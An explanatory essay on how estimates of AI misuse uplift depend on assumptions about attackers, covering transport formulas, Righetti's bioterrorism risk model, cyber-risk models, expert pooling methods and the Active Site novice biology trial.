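# How estimates of AI misuse uplift depend on the assumed attacker distribution

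## What it means to carry an uplift estimate over to attackers

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. To study misuse, researchers set harmful tasks, or harmless stand-ins for them, and check whether people with a chatbot get further than comparable people with a search engine. AI developers and governments use the results when they decide whether and how to release a model. Because the studies test volunteers and the decision is about attackers, applying the results requires a short calculation and several assumptions. Nearly all of the difficulty is in choosing the assumptions.

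*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, documents that organizations use "uplift" in different ways. RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI; the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks; OpenAI has used it for changes between model versions. For misuse, the useful definition is how much access to an AI system changes a person's chance of completing a task, compared with existing tools such as the internet. This change can be zero or negative. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) also uses conventional tools as the baseline, because what an attacker could already do with a search engine should not be attributed to the model.

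### Two arms, two success rates

In the standard design, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, or arms. One arm uses only the internet, and the other uses the internet and an AI system. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of this kind with 153 novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Because assignment is random, the arms differ systematically only in their access to AI, so any gap between their success rates is due to either that access or chance.

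There are two ways to report the gap. Absolute uplift is the difference between the two success rates, in percentage points. Relative uplift is their ratio. They can leave very different impressions of one result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is a gain of some 12 points, with most answers still wrong, and the paper's headline figure for it is "4.16×". (The confidence interval attached to that figure is for an odds ratio, a third measure, which compares successes per failure. The plain ratio of 17 to 5 is about 3.4.)

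Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it has no units and can be compared across tasks. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, which they propose to treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That makes sense if the true unaided rate is zero, but in a small trial of a hard task, zero successes may only mean that the rate is low. Absolute uplift stays finite in both cases and translates directly into risk. If 100 attackers each make one attempt, an absolute uplift of 10 percentage points means ten more expected successes. Calculating that number from a ratio requires the unaided rate.

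### The transport formula

Researchers cannot enrol real attackers in uplift studies. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who run such studies. The practitioners described relying on students, professionals or domain experts, whose motives and constraints differ systematically from those of attackers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most such studies will use college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI systems. Some organisations test their own staff or people with security clearances, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that both groups may have skills many attackers lack.

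Patients in drug trials differ from patients in ordinary clinics, much as participants in uplift studies differ from attackers, and statisticians correct for this by recalculating the trial's result for the clinic's patients. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, use the term "transportability" when the new population includes people who could not have joined the trial, a description that roughly fits attackers. The method is to estimate the effect separately for each kind of person in the trial, then average those effects using the new population's mix of people instead of the trial's.

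With attackers sorted into a handful of types, numbered by k, the recipe becomes

**transported uplift = Σₖ qₖτₖ = q₁τ₁ + q₂τ₂ + …**

Here τₖ is the absolute uplift for type k, taken from the trial, and qₖ is that type's share of all attackers. The shares sum to one and make up the attacker distribution. The calculation changes only the population and keeps the trial's model and task, so it doesn't show whether the result would hold for next year's model.

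Take an invented trial with 200 volunteers and two types, people with a science degree and people without one.

| Type | Success, internet only | Success, with AI | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift | Share of volunteers | Assumed share of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science degree | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 | 80% | 20% |
| No science degree | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2.0 | 20% | 80% |

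Average uplift is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 points among the volunteers and 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points among the assumed attackers. The trial's estimate of 25 points is correct for the people who took part, but two and a half times too large for the attackers.

Relative uplift hardly moves. The volunteers go from 17% to 42%, a ratio of about 2.5, and the attackers from 8% to 18%, a ratio of 2.25. A reader who saw only the ratios would conclude that the choice of population made little difference. (The 2.25 comes from transporting the two success rates and then dividing. Averaging the two types' ratios with the attacker shares gives 2.1, which is wrong, because types that succeed more often unaided count for more in the overall ratio.)

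For medical studies, Dahabreh and colleagues assume that researchers have a sample of the target population with everyone's characteristics recorded, so the mix of people can be estimated from data. No such sample of attackers exists, so in the misuse case the mix, q, is an assumption, even though it enters the formula in the same way as a measured one would.

### When the attacker distribution matters

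If both types had gained 25 points, the transported uplift would be 25 points for any attacker distribution, because a weighted average of equal values is that same value. We would not need to know who the attackers are to calculate it.

The attacker distribution matters when some characteristic is an effect modifier, meaning that the size of the uplift depends on it, as it does on a science degree in the example. If q is the share of attackers who hold a degree, the transported uplift is 5 + 25q points, so every ten percentage points of error in q shifts the estimate by 2.5 points, however carefully the researchers ran the trial. A characteristic that only makes people better at the task, with or without AI, does not cause this problem. Even if degree holders succeeded far more often than everyone else, their share among attackers would not affect the estimate as long as AI added the same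 number of points to both groups.

However, whether uplift is "the same for everyone" depends on whether it is measured in relative or absolute terms. An AI system that doubled everyone's chance of success would give everyone the same relative uplift, but it would add 5 percentage points for a person who starts at 5% and 20 for one who starts at 20%. If starting chances differ by education, absolute uplift would then vary with education even though relative uplift would not. A claim that a characteristic "does not matter" is therefore incomplete without the scale.

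### The assumption of like response

The formula applies τₖ, estimated from volunteers, to attackers. This is valid only if attackers gain as much from AI, on average, as volunteers with the same recorded characteristics. For example, attackers with a science degree must gain as much as volunteers with a science degree. Dahabreh and colleagues require that, among people with the same characteristics, the success rate in each arm be the same in the trial and the target population, a condition they call "strong and untestable". They also show that for absolute uplift, only the difference in success rates between the arms needs to be the same.

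Even the weaker version of this assumption is easy to doubt for attackers. An attacker may be more determined than a paid volunteer, and persistence may be what it takes to get useful help from a chatbot. But a determined attacker might also have found the answer online anyway, and so gain less from the chatbot. So a trial could overestimate or underestimate uplift for attackers. Taking part in a trial can also change how people perform, regardless of who they are. *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (2024) drops the usual assumption that participation has no effect of its own, but the method then estimates how the target population would perform inside the trial. For misuse, that means how attackers would perform in a supervised laboratory with fixed hours, rather than in the conditions they would actually work in.

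Recording more characteristics makes the assumption more plausible, because the volunteers and attackers being compared are then alike in more respects. STREAM (ChemBio) reports that researchers it consulted found it helpful to record education, background in the field, experience with AI, and cognitive or behavioural features. But each added characteristic divides the volunteers into smaller groups and requires matching information about attackers. For example, knowing that patience modifies uplift is of little use without knowing how patient attackers are.

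One could instead assume that only the ratio carries over. *Causal inference under transportability assumptions for conditional relative effect measures* (2024) presents this as a formal version of the common intuition that relative effects are fairly stable across populations, and *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (2022) shows that it is a weaker assumption than matching success rates. But it requires knowing how often the target population succeeds without the treatment. Both papers consider a population in which everyone still receives the control treatment, as patients do before a new drug comes to market, so the unaided rate can be observed. There is no such record for attackers. Assuming a stable ratio therefore replaces one unknown with another, the attackers' unaided success rate, and I see no general reason to expect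 that rate to be easier to guess.

The trial gives no τₖ for a type it did not include, so any figure for that type is extrapolated from other types. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) notes, however, that such gaps can in principle be detected.

### Three separate uncertainties

A transported estimate can be wrong because of sampling error in the τₖ, ignorance of q, or unmeasured effect modifiers. Sampling error arises because other volunteers, or a different random assignment to arms, would have produced different success rates. Ignorance of q means not knowing how common each type is among attackers. An unmeasured effect modifier is an unrecorded characteristic that changes the uplift. If attackers and volunteers of the same type differ in it, the assumption of like response fails. *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population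 generalization of treatment effects* (Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues, 2016) shows that, in a simple linear model, an unmeasured characteristic causes error only if it changes the effect and its average differs between the two populations.

The invented trial shows how differently more data affects the three. If each type splits evenly between the arms, the transported estimate of 10 points has a 95% margin of sampling error of roughly 13 points either way. This figure uses the usual approximation, which is crude here because each arm has only 20 people without a degree. The margin is slightly wider than the 12 points for the volunteers' own average because the attacker distribution puts most of its weight on the type with the fewest volunteers.

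Recruiting 20,000 people instead of 200 would shrink the margin of sampling error to about 1.3 points, but it would not reduce the other two uncertainties. If we know only that between 10% and 50% of attackers hold a science degree, the uplift estimate for attackers could still be anywhere from 7.5 to 17.5 points. And if attackers of both types gain 4 points less than volunteers of the same type, for some unrecorded reason, the true uplift at the original 20% share is 6 points. The estimate from the larger trial would be 10, with an interval too narrow to include 6.

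### Ranges and tipping points

Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and stated assumptions narrow it to a range rather than a single value, however large the sample. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) recommends starting from the data with as few assumptions as possible, then adding assumptions and reporting how much each one narrows the range. In the example, assuming like response but nothing about q gives a range of 5 to 30 points. Adding the assumption that at most half of attackers hold a science degree narrows it to between 5 and 17.5 points. Reporting both ranges lets readers who reject the added assumption see how much difference it makes.

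Sensitivity analysis, which Molinari calls a complementary approach, starts instead with assumptions strong enough to give a single number, then relaxes the doubtful ones. A sensitivity parameter, such as the 4-point shortfall above, specifies how badly an assumption fails. Analysts cannot estimate this parameter from the data, so they try a series of values and report the result for each.

A tipping point is the smallest departure from an assumption that would change the conclusion. Suppose a developer would restrict a model if uplift among attackers reached 15 points. If 20% of attackers hold degrees, as the developer assumes, the estimate is 10 points and the developer would not restrict the model. The estimate reaches 15 points when the share is 40%, so the conclusion changes only if degree holders are at least twice as common among attackers as the developer assumed. Asiaee, Pal and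 Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, compute a similar threshold for unmeasured effect modifiers, which they call a robustness value. Neither threshold is an estimate of how likely such a departure is, and the trial has no data on how many attackers hold degrees.

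## Where descriptions of the attacker population come from

Analysts can build the attacker shares in the transport formula from two other quantities: Nₖ, the number of people of type k, and rₖ, the fraction of them who would attempt an attack in a given year. The type's share of attackers is then

**qₖ = Nₖrₖ / (N₁r₁ + N₂r₂ + …)**

Education statistics and censuses give a fair idea of Nₖ. The attempt rate is much harder to estimate, because attempts are rare and many never become public.

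*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates both quantities for one scenario, in which a "lone wolf" tries to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. A lone wolf is one person, or a group of at most five, with no direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The model, published by the AI policy research institute GovAI, multiplies six numbers: the people with the relevant education and enough money, the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would get past the practical obstacles outside it, the yearly attempt rate, the chance that a release causes an epidemic, and the resulting deaths. The first four describe attackers, and the evidence for them comes from past plots, records of conventional terrorism, population statistics and expert judgement.

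### Past plots and terrorism records

Past plots are the most direct evidence, but there are very few of them. Righetti cites a database with 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom appear to have had a STEM degree (science, technology, engineering or mathematics). Even if those 13 were a random sample of all attackers, the true share with a degree could be from roughly 20% to 80%. In the previous section's invented trial, where the transported uplift is 5 + 25q points, a share of 20% gives an uplift of 10 points and a share of 80% gives 25.

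The recorded cases are also not a random sample, because public databases can miss plots that the police foiled or the plotter abandoned. For ricin, a poison, Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend such an attack, over thirty times the public figure. Missing cases bias the estimated share of each attacker type only if the records miss a larger fraction of attempts by some types than by others. If the fraction is the same for every type, it cancels in the formula above. A trained biologist probably attracts less suspicion than an amateur doing the same things, and if so, the records understate the share of trained attackers.

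No terrorist has ever deliberately caused an epidemic, so an analyst using the case record has to decide which past plotters would have chosen a virus if they could have made one. Righetti estimates that there were about two such cases in thirty years among people with STEM degrees.

Records of conventional terrorism contain many more cases, but these are mostly shootings and bombings, which require different skills and may attract different people. The number of attacks also rises and falls over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, so an attacker distribution that fits one decade may not fit the next.

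### Three types by education

Righetti sorts potential attackers into three types by education. He thinks each range in brackets has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory without AI | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
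| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |

The top row has the best support. For the PhDs, he starts with about 2,600 relevant American doctorates a year and multiplies by 16, the number of working-age year groups after a discount for smaller classes and outdated skills. He then keeps the 60% or so who could afford the equipment and multiplies by 3.5 to scale from the United States to the world. The product is roughly 100,000, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

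The number of experts depends on how "expert" is defined. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose figure Righetti discusses, counted little more than 500 new American experts a year because he included only people who already have all the necessary skills. Righetti counts people who could acquire the skills with practice, and compensates by assuming a lower success rate. Either choice can give a sensible total. But a trial's "experts" might not fit the definition used in the headcount, in which case τₖ and qₖ would refer to different people.

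Education is also only one way to sort people. Righetti says they could instead be divided by wealth or by "agenticness", roughly the ability to take initiative, but he chose education because the literature discusses expertise at length and the data exist. He uses wealth only to decide who is counted. If uplift depends more on initiative than on degrees, types based on education will miss the more important difference, and estimates will rest on the assumption that people of the same type respond alike even when they differ in initiative.

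### The attempt rate

The attempt rates are Righetti's own judgement, which he formed by comparing several methods:

| Basis | Attempts per million people per year | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| Past plots with biological and similar weapons | about 0.01 (STEM degree) | rough estimate |
| Comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents | about 0.1 | rough estimate |
| Number of people with certain extreme beliefs, times how often such people turn violent | 0.00002 to 0.01 | lower bound |
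| Survey of experts and forecasters | 0.01 to 100 (STEM), 1 to 100 (PhD) | upper bound |

The highest figure is five million times the lowest. His figure of 0.03 for STEM bachelors lies between the two rough estimates. He treats the survey as an upper bound because some answers seemed unreasonably high to him, and he suspects that those respondents misread the question. He may be right, but this means he gives little weight to the only method that used a large panel when he sets the model's least certain input.

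The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* is a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had studied biology or medicine. That background is much more useful for judging how hard a task is than for estimating how many people would want to attempt it.

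Righetti multiplies the attempt rate by the number of people who could succeed to estimate the number of successful attacks. An attacker distribution also has to include people who would try and fail. Using his rates for both purposes assumes that, within a type, capable people are no more likely to attempt an attack than incapable ones. Several of his interviewees doubted a similar assumption, since a person who expects to succeed has more reason to try.

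The same reasoning implies that AI can change the attacker distribution. In the scenario with a more capable AI system, Righetti leaves the attempt rate of PhDs unchanged but doubles it for people with STEM bachelor's degrees and for everyone else. The transport formula uses a single set of shares, so an analyst has to say whether they describe attackers before or after the system's release. An uplift trial can't detect this change, because the researchers decide who makes an attempt.

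### How long attackers persist

A volunteer works for as long as the trial lasts, while an attacker can give up after a month or continue for two years. Righetti therefore estimates how quickly attackers drop out. Of those who put in at least one month, he expects 32% to last three months (90% range 20–60%), 16% to last six (7–40%), 8% to last twelve (2–30%) and 4% to last twenty-four (1–20%). On these estimates, about half of the remaining attackers give up each time the duration doubles.

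His case studies of bombers and of people who pursued biological agents suggest more persistence, with 46–58% still active at three months. The survey's medians, about 35% at three months and 1% at twenty-four months, are closer to his curve. He also checked the curve against how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He applies one curve to all three types, although he thinks PhDs might persist longer because they expect to succeed.

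The curve matters because most successes without AI come from the few who persist. Combining the survey's medians, Righetti calculates that 63% of successes among people with STEM bachelor's degrees would come from those who put in at least a year. To raise the overall success rate much, an AI system would have to help the majority who stop within three to six months. The uplift from AI may therefore depend on how long attackers persist.

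### From one trial result to a risk estimate

Righetti then supposes that a trial finds AI raises the laboratory success rate of people with STEM bachelor's degrees by 10 percentage points, and that AI also helps with planning. In his model, the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic then rises from 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) to about 1% (0.15–13%).

That trial would measure the uplift for only one of the three types. Righetti assumes the uplift for the other two, raising the PhDs' success rate from 20% to 40% and everyone else's from about 0.1% to 1%. (The 0.1% comes from his summary tables; his detailed estimate is 0.05%.) These assumptions are reasonable, but the model can produce an estimate without testing volunteers of either type.

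Eleven people reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Six were subject specialists, whom Righetti chose partly for their differing published views. The other five were superforecasters, whom the Forecasting Research Institute recommended for the quality of their answers to its survey. Righetti advised the reviewers to spend about five hours on the task, and paid each specialist $1,000 and each superforecaster $400. The reviewers gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for every input, saw what the model implied, and could then give a different overall estimate. Afterwards they saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own.

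The group medians were close to Righetti's figures for the world without AI. They were somewhat lower than his in the AI scenario, where the specialists' median for the yearly risk was 0.6%, compared with his 1%. This agreement supports his estimates less than independent answers would, because the reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning before they answered. Righetti acknowledges that reviewers who know the argument give better informed answers but also tend to stay near the numbers they have just read. The larger survey avoided this problem because its participants had not seen his estimates.

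### Cyberattackers, and a taxonomy without numbers

For cybercrime, records of past attacks are more plentiful. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of attack for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Each model has four inputs: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They took the starting values, for attackers with little or no AI, from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They then asked how each input would change as AI systems solved harder tasks on two cybersecurity benchmarks.

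Nine experts provided estimates for one of the nine models in a modified Delphi study, in which panel members give estimates, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. For the full set of models, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts. They agreed less with the human experts on quantities such as the number of attackers, where they often predicted much smaller increases and gave narrower ranges. The narrower ranges are not evidence that these quantities are better known.

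The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, including the numbers of attackers and attempts, than for probabilities. This is partly because probabilities, unlike numbers of attackers, cannot exceed one. But an attacker distribution consists of the numbers of attackers and attempts, so it depends on the inputs on which the experts differed most.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers in more detail but does not estimate how many there are. Its taxonomy has six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Infrastructure has four levels and the other attributes have five each. A profile combines one level from each attribute, so there are 12,500 possible profiles.

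Zhang derived the attributes and levels from published work on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity, without pooling judgements from a panel. The levels for money rest mainly on forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost $50,000 or less. For time horizon, he uses two sources, which he calls proxies. The first is an American database of 1,360 terrorism cases, only 272 of which had usable information on timing. The second, for cyberattacks, is data on the time between a break-in and its discovery, which leaves out the preparation.

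The taxonomy helps researchers state whom a trial is meant to represent, and it shows how much a label like "STEM bachelor" leaves unspecified. But it doesn't give the share of attackers who fit each profile, and a few dozen cases are too few to estimate 12,500 shares. Analysts therefore have to merge most of the profiles, which groups together people who may respond to AI quite differently.

### What pooling can hide

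Two methods of combining experts' estimates of the same share can lead to opposite decisions. Righetti took the median of the reviewers' 5th percentiles and the median of their 95th percentiles. Murray and colleagues ran a separate simulation for each expert and merged the results into a mixture, a distribution that keeps every expert's range of outcomes.

Suppose three experts estimate what share of attackers have a science degree, and their 90% ranges are 5–15%, 25–35% and 85–95%. The median of the lower ends is 25% and the median of the upper ends is 35%, so the combined range is the same as the second expert's. In the invented trial, this range gives an uplift of about 11 to 14 points, and the developer who restricts a model at 15 points would not restrict it. A mixture that weights the experts equally has a mean of about 43%, which gives an uplift of about 16 points, so the developer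 would restrict the model even though no expert thinks 43% is likely. Readers can see the experts' disagreement in the mixture's 90% range for uplift, roughly 7 to 28 points, but not in its mean.

Similarly, for several inputs in Righetti's review, two reviewers gave 90% ranges that do not overlap, so at least one of them must be wrong or very unlucky. Righetti reports this and plots every individual answer, but a reader who saw only the group medians would think the reviewers broadly agreed.

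A chart from the Forecasting Research Institute shows the experts' median forecasts with a 95% confidence interval for the median. The interval indicates how much the median might shift with a different sample of experts. It narrows as more experts take part, even if they disagree just as much.

Medians and equal-weight mixtures also don't account for how good each expert is. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights experts by performance. Each expert first gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert does not. The analyst then scores each expert on calibration, which is high if about 90% of the true answers fall between the expert's 5th and 95th percentiles, and on informativeness, which is high if those ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts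 with very poor calibration get no weight.

In the example, if the third expert did badly on the seed questions and the other two did equally well, the mean share would fall to 20% and the uplift to 10 points. If only the third did well, the uplift would be 27.5 points. Equal weighting avoids these swings and needs no seed questions, but it tends to give wide ranges. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two methods on 33 expert panels, testing the weights on seed questions that had not been used to set them. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the panels on a combined score for calibration and informativeness, although equal weighting was better calibrated.

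Those panels had seed questions close to their subject, but good seed questions about attackers are scarce because hardly anyone knows the true number of attempts. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey contained something like one. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, and OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. An analyst could give more weight to those who came closest, but people who are right about AI progress may not be much better at judging the number of would-be terrorists. Analysts could also ask about little-known conventional plots, which are closer to the subject. Until someone shows that skill at such questions carries over, it seems safer to weight participants equally and publish every individual answer.

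### The charge of false precision

An attempt rate of 0.03 per million is one person's judgement, though it looks like a measurement. Analysts have long disputed whether such numbers should be used for terrorism at all. Righetti himself notes that two studies of nuclear terrorism used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. It also takes a long time to correct the numbers from experience. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, the probability of ten years without one is about 90%. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the probability is 99%, so a decade without an attack barely helps distinguish the two rates.

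Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which verbal assessments do not. They also advise against using their exact figures to make decisions at this stage. Another reply is that anyone who applies a trial's results to attackers has to make numerical assumptions about them. A developer who treats the volunteers' average as the risk from attackers assumes that attackers have the same mix of characteristics as the volunteers, which is as precise an assumption as any of Righetti's and harder to defend.

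These replies justify writing the numbers down, but they don't make the ranges around them reliable. A 90% range based on judgement is itself a judgement, and it depends on the analyst having chosen the right attacker types. It also doesn't show whether the errors in different estimates are related. An error that multiplies all three attempt rates by the same factor cancels out of the attacker shares, as a uniform gap in the records does, but separate errors could change the shares a great deal. For an uplift estimate, experts would do better to judge the ratios between the types' attempt rates, which the formula needs, than to judge each rate separately.

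### Novices, experts or groups

Developers disagree about which attackers to worry about. Zhang compared twelve developers' published safety policies. For chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI's policy refers to "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background, Microsoft's covers both PhD-level experts and people with a STEM education, and Meta's ranges from small cells with little skill to groups with extensive resources. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe the attackers.

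Righetti argues for focusing on novices because AI can change the outcome most for people who would fail without it, and there are far more of them. He cites an expert assessment that gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled individuals 55–75%. Groups with some resources, at 40–50%, could plausibly succeed already. But this doesn't show that AI would help them little, since a group that succeeds 45% of the time could still gain up to 55 percentage points.

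Trained biologists are a small group but may account for much of the risk. In Righetti's model without AI, the 150,000 PhDs account for a yearly attack probability of 0.35%, compared with 0.1% for the 20 million STEM bachelors and 0.05% for everyone else. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. A trial with novices would be weak evidence of how much AI would help someone with his training. One of Zhang's example profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher who already has the knowledge and might use AI for planning, and he suggests testing that case with PhD-level participants.

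For individuals, the transport formula can include both novices and experts as types, weighted by how often they would attempt an attack. The disagreement is then about the values of qₖ and τₖ. However, successes may not be equally harmful. Righetti gives all three types the same chance of causing an epidemic once they release a virus, but in the median answers of both groups of reviewers, that chance differed by type. If skilled attackers do more damage per success, averaging success rates gives them too little weight.

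Groups are harder to include because a team can divide the work and survive the failure of one member. Its uplift is therefore not the average of its members' uplifts, and a trial of people working alone does not measure it. Zhang cites research linking the size and connections of terrorist organisations to how many people they kill. Righetti quotes a biosecurity analysis according to which small ideological organisations are the most relevant actors and lone wolves lack the resources. His definition excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and later used sarin gas, because it had more than five members working on weapons. He therefore suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

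The scenarios in the cyber models involve attackers of very different ability, and Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI gave more help to the less capable attackers or the more capable ones.

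## What trials show about who gains most from AI

The mix of attackers affects an uplift estimate only if some people gain more from AI than others. Researchers can test for this among their volunteers, for example by comparing the uplift of more and less experienced people. Hong and colleagues did so in the largest laboratory trial so far and found no characteristic that clearly changed the uplift.

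### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 novices to an internet-only arm and 77 to an arm that also had AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI. Participants then worked alone on five laboratory tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus) formed the core sequence, a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which arm each came from.

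| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Absolute uplift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% (42 of 76) | 68.8% (53 of 77) | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) |

Neither difference is statistically significant, although cell culture comes close (P = 0.059 in a one-sided test). Success rates were higher with AI in all five tasks except molecular cloning. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. AI seems to have helped people get started and make progress more than it helped them finish.

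Only nine participants across both arms completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and specialists and superforecasters surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting an AI effect that doubled the odds of success. One of the trial's co-authors wrote in an essay published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

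### The volunteers and the subgroup tests

The volunteers were mostly undergraduates (81%), with an average age of about 24. Half studied biological sciences, about a third studied other STEM subjects, and the rest came from the humanities or elsewhere. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in cell culture, molecular cloning or the laboratory method used in the fifth task. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, 84% scored 10 or less, and the average score was below 5.

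Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI on cell culture varied with three personal characteristics. They measured the effect as an odds ratio, which was about 1.8 across all volunteers (53 successes to 24 failures with AI, 42 to 34 without). The table gives the factor by which this odds ratio changes when a characteristic rises by one standard deviation. A factor of 1 means the characteristic makes no difference to the effect. The last two columns are a rough conversion of the trial's figures into percentage points.

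| Characteristic | P | Change in odds ratio per standard deviation (95% interval) | Uplift one standard deviation below average | Uplift one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.90 | 0.94 (0.39–2.27) | 16 points | 10 points |
| Biology experience | 0.27 | 0.68 (0.34–1.36) | 22 points | 5 points |
| AI experience | 0.12 | 0.57 (0.28–1.16) | 26 points | 1 point |

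Each P value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if the characteristic made no difference to the odds ratio. None of the three is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the best estimates still show large differences for the two kinds of experience. For AI experience, they suggest that people who had used AI least gained 26 points and people who had used it most gained almost nothing.

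Reasoning ability predicted success but did not clearly change the effect of AI. Each additional standard deviation of reasoning ability multiplied the odds of success by 1.95 in the arm without AI and by 1.84 in the arm with it.

Hong and colleagues also checked whether people who used AI more did better. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. Neither the amount of use nor the number of images predicted success at cell culture. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between arms, because people chose how much to use AI, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

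### From "no modifier found" to "any attackers"

It is tempting to conclude that, since no modifier was found, the trial's result holds for any attackers. That argument needs at least four premises:

1. The tests would have revealed any characteristic that changed the uplift substantially.
2. If AI multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, everyone has the same uplift.
3. What is true of cell culture is true of the whole sequence.
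4. What is true among the volunteers is true of people unlike them.

It also assumes that no unrecorded characteristic matters, which tests of recorded characteristics cannot show.

**Would the tests have revealed a modifier?** A short calculation shows how large a difference the trial could have missed. Divide the volunteers into two equal halves, the more and the less experienced, with about 38 people from each half in each arm. At the success rates seen in cell culture, the standard error of the uplift in one half (the typical size of its sampling error) is

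**√[(0.55 × 0.45 + 0.69 × 0.31) / 38] ≈ 0.11, or 11 points.**

The difference between the halves contains the sampling error of both, so its standard error is √2 × 11, or about 16 points. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference has to be 2.8 times that standard error, or about 44 points. Even if AI had added 35 points for one half and taken away 8 from the other, there would have been about a one in five chance of not finding a significant difference.

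A more plausible difference would be 20 points, for example uplifts of 24 and 4 points. The trial had about a 25% chance of detecting a difference of that size. It would have needed around 730 volunteers for an 80% chance, or about 2,900 if the difference were 10 points. In general, detecting a difference in uplift between two halves of a trial takes four times as many people as detecting an overall uplift of the same size.

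Hong and colleagues used the full scale of each characteristic, which wastes less information than splitting people into halves, but the intervals in the table lead to much the same answer. For either kind of experience, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a modifier only if each standard deviation changed the odds ratio by a factor of about 2.7. That corresponds to a gap of roughly 40 points between people one standard deviation below average and those one above.

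The trial is even less informative about attacker types defined by education, such as Righetti's biology PhDs, STEM bachelors and everyone else. No volunteer had a doctorate, and only 22 reported a bachelor's or master's degree, 7 in the internet-only arm and 15 in the AI arm. An estimate of the cell culture uplift for these 22 people would have a margin of error of about 44 points either way.

The same odds ratio gives different uplifts to people who start from different success rates. An odds ratio of 1.8 adds 14 percentage points for someone who starts at 55%, but only about 4 for someone who starts at 5%. This is why the table shows somewhat different uplifts for weaker and stronger reasoners, although the odds ratio hardly changes.

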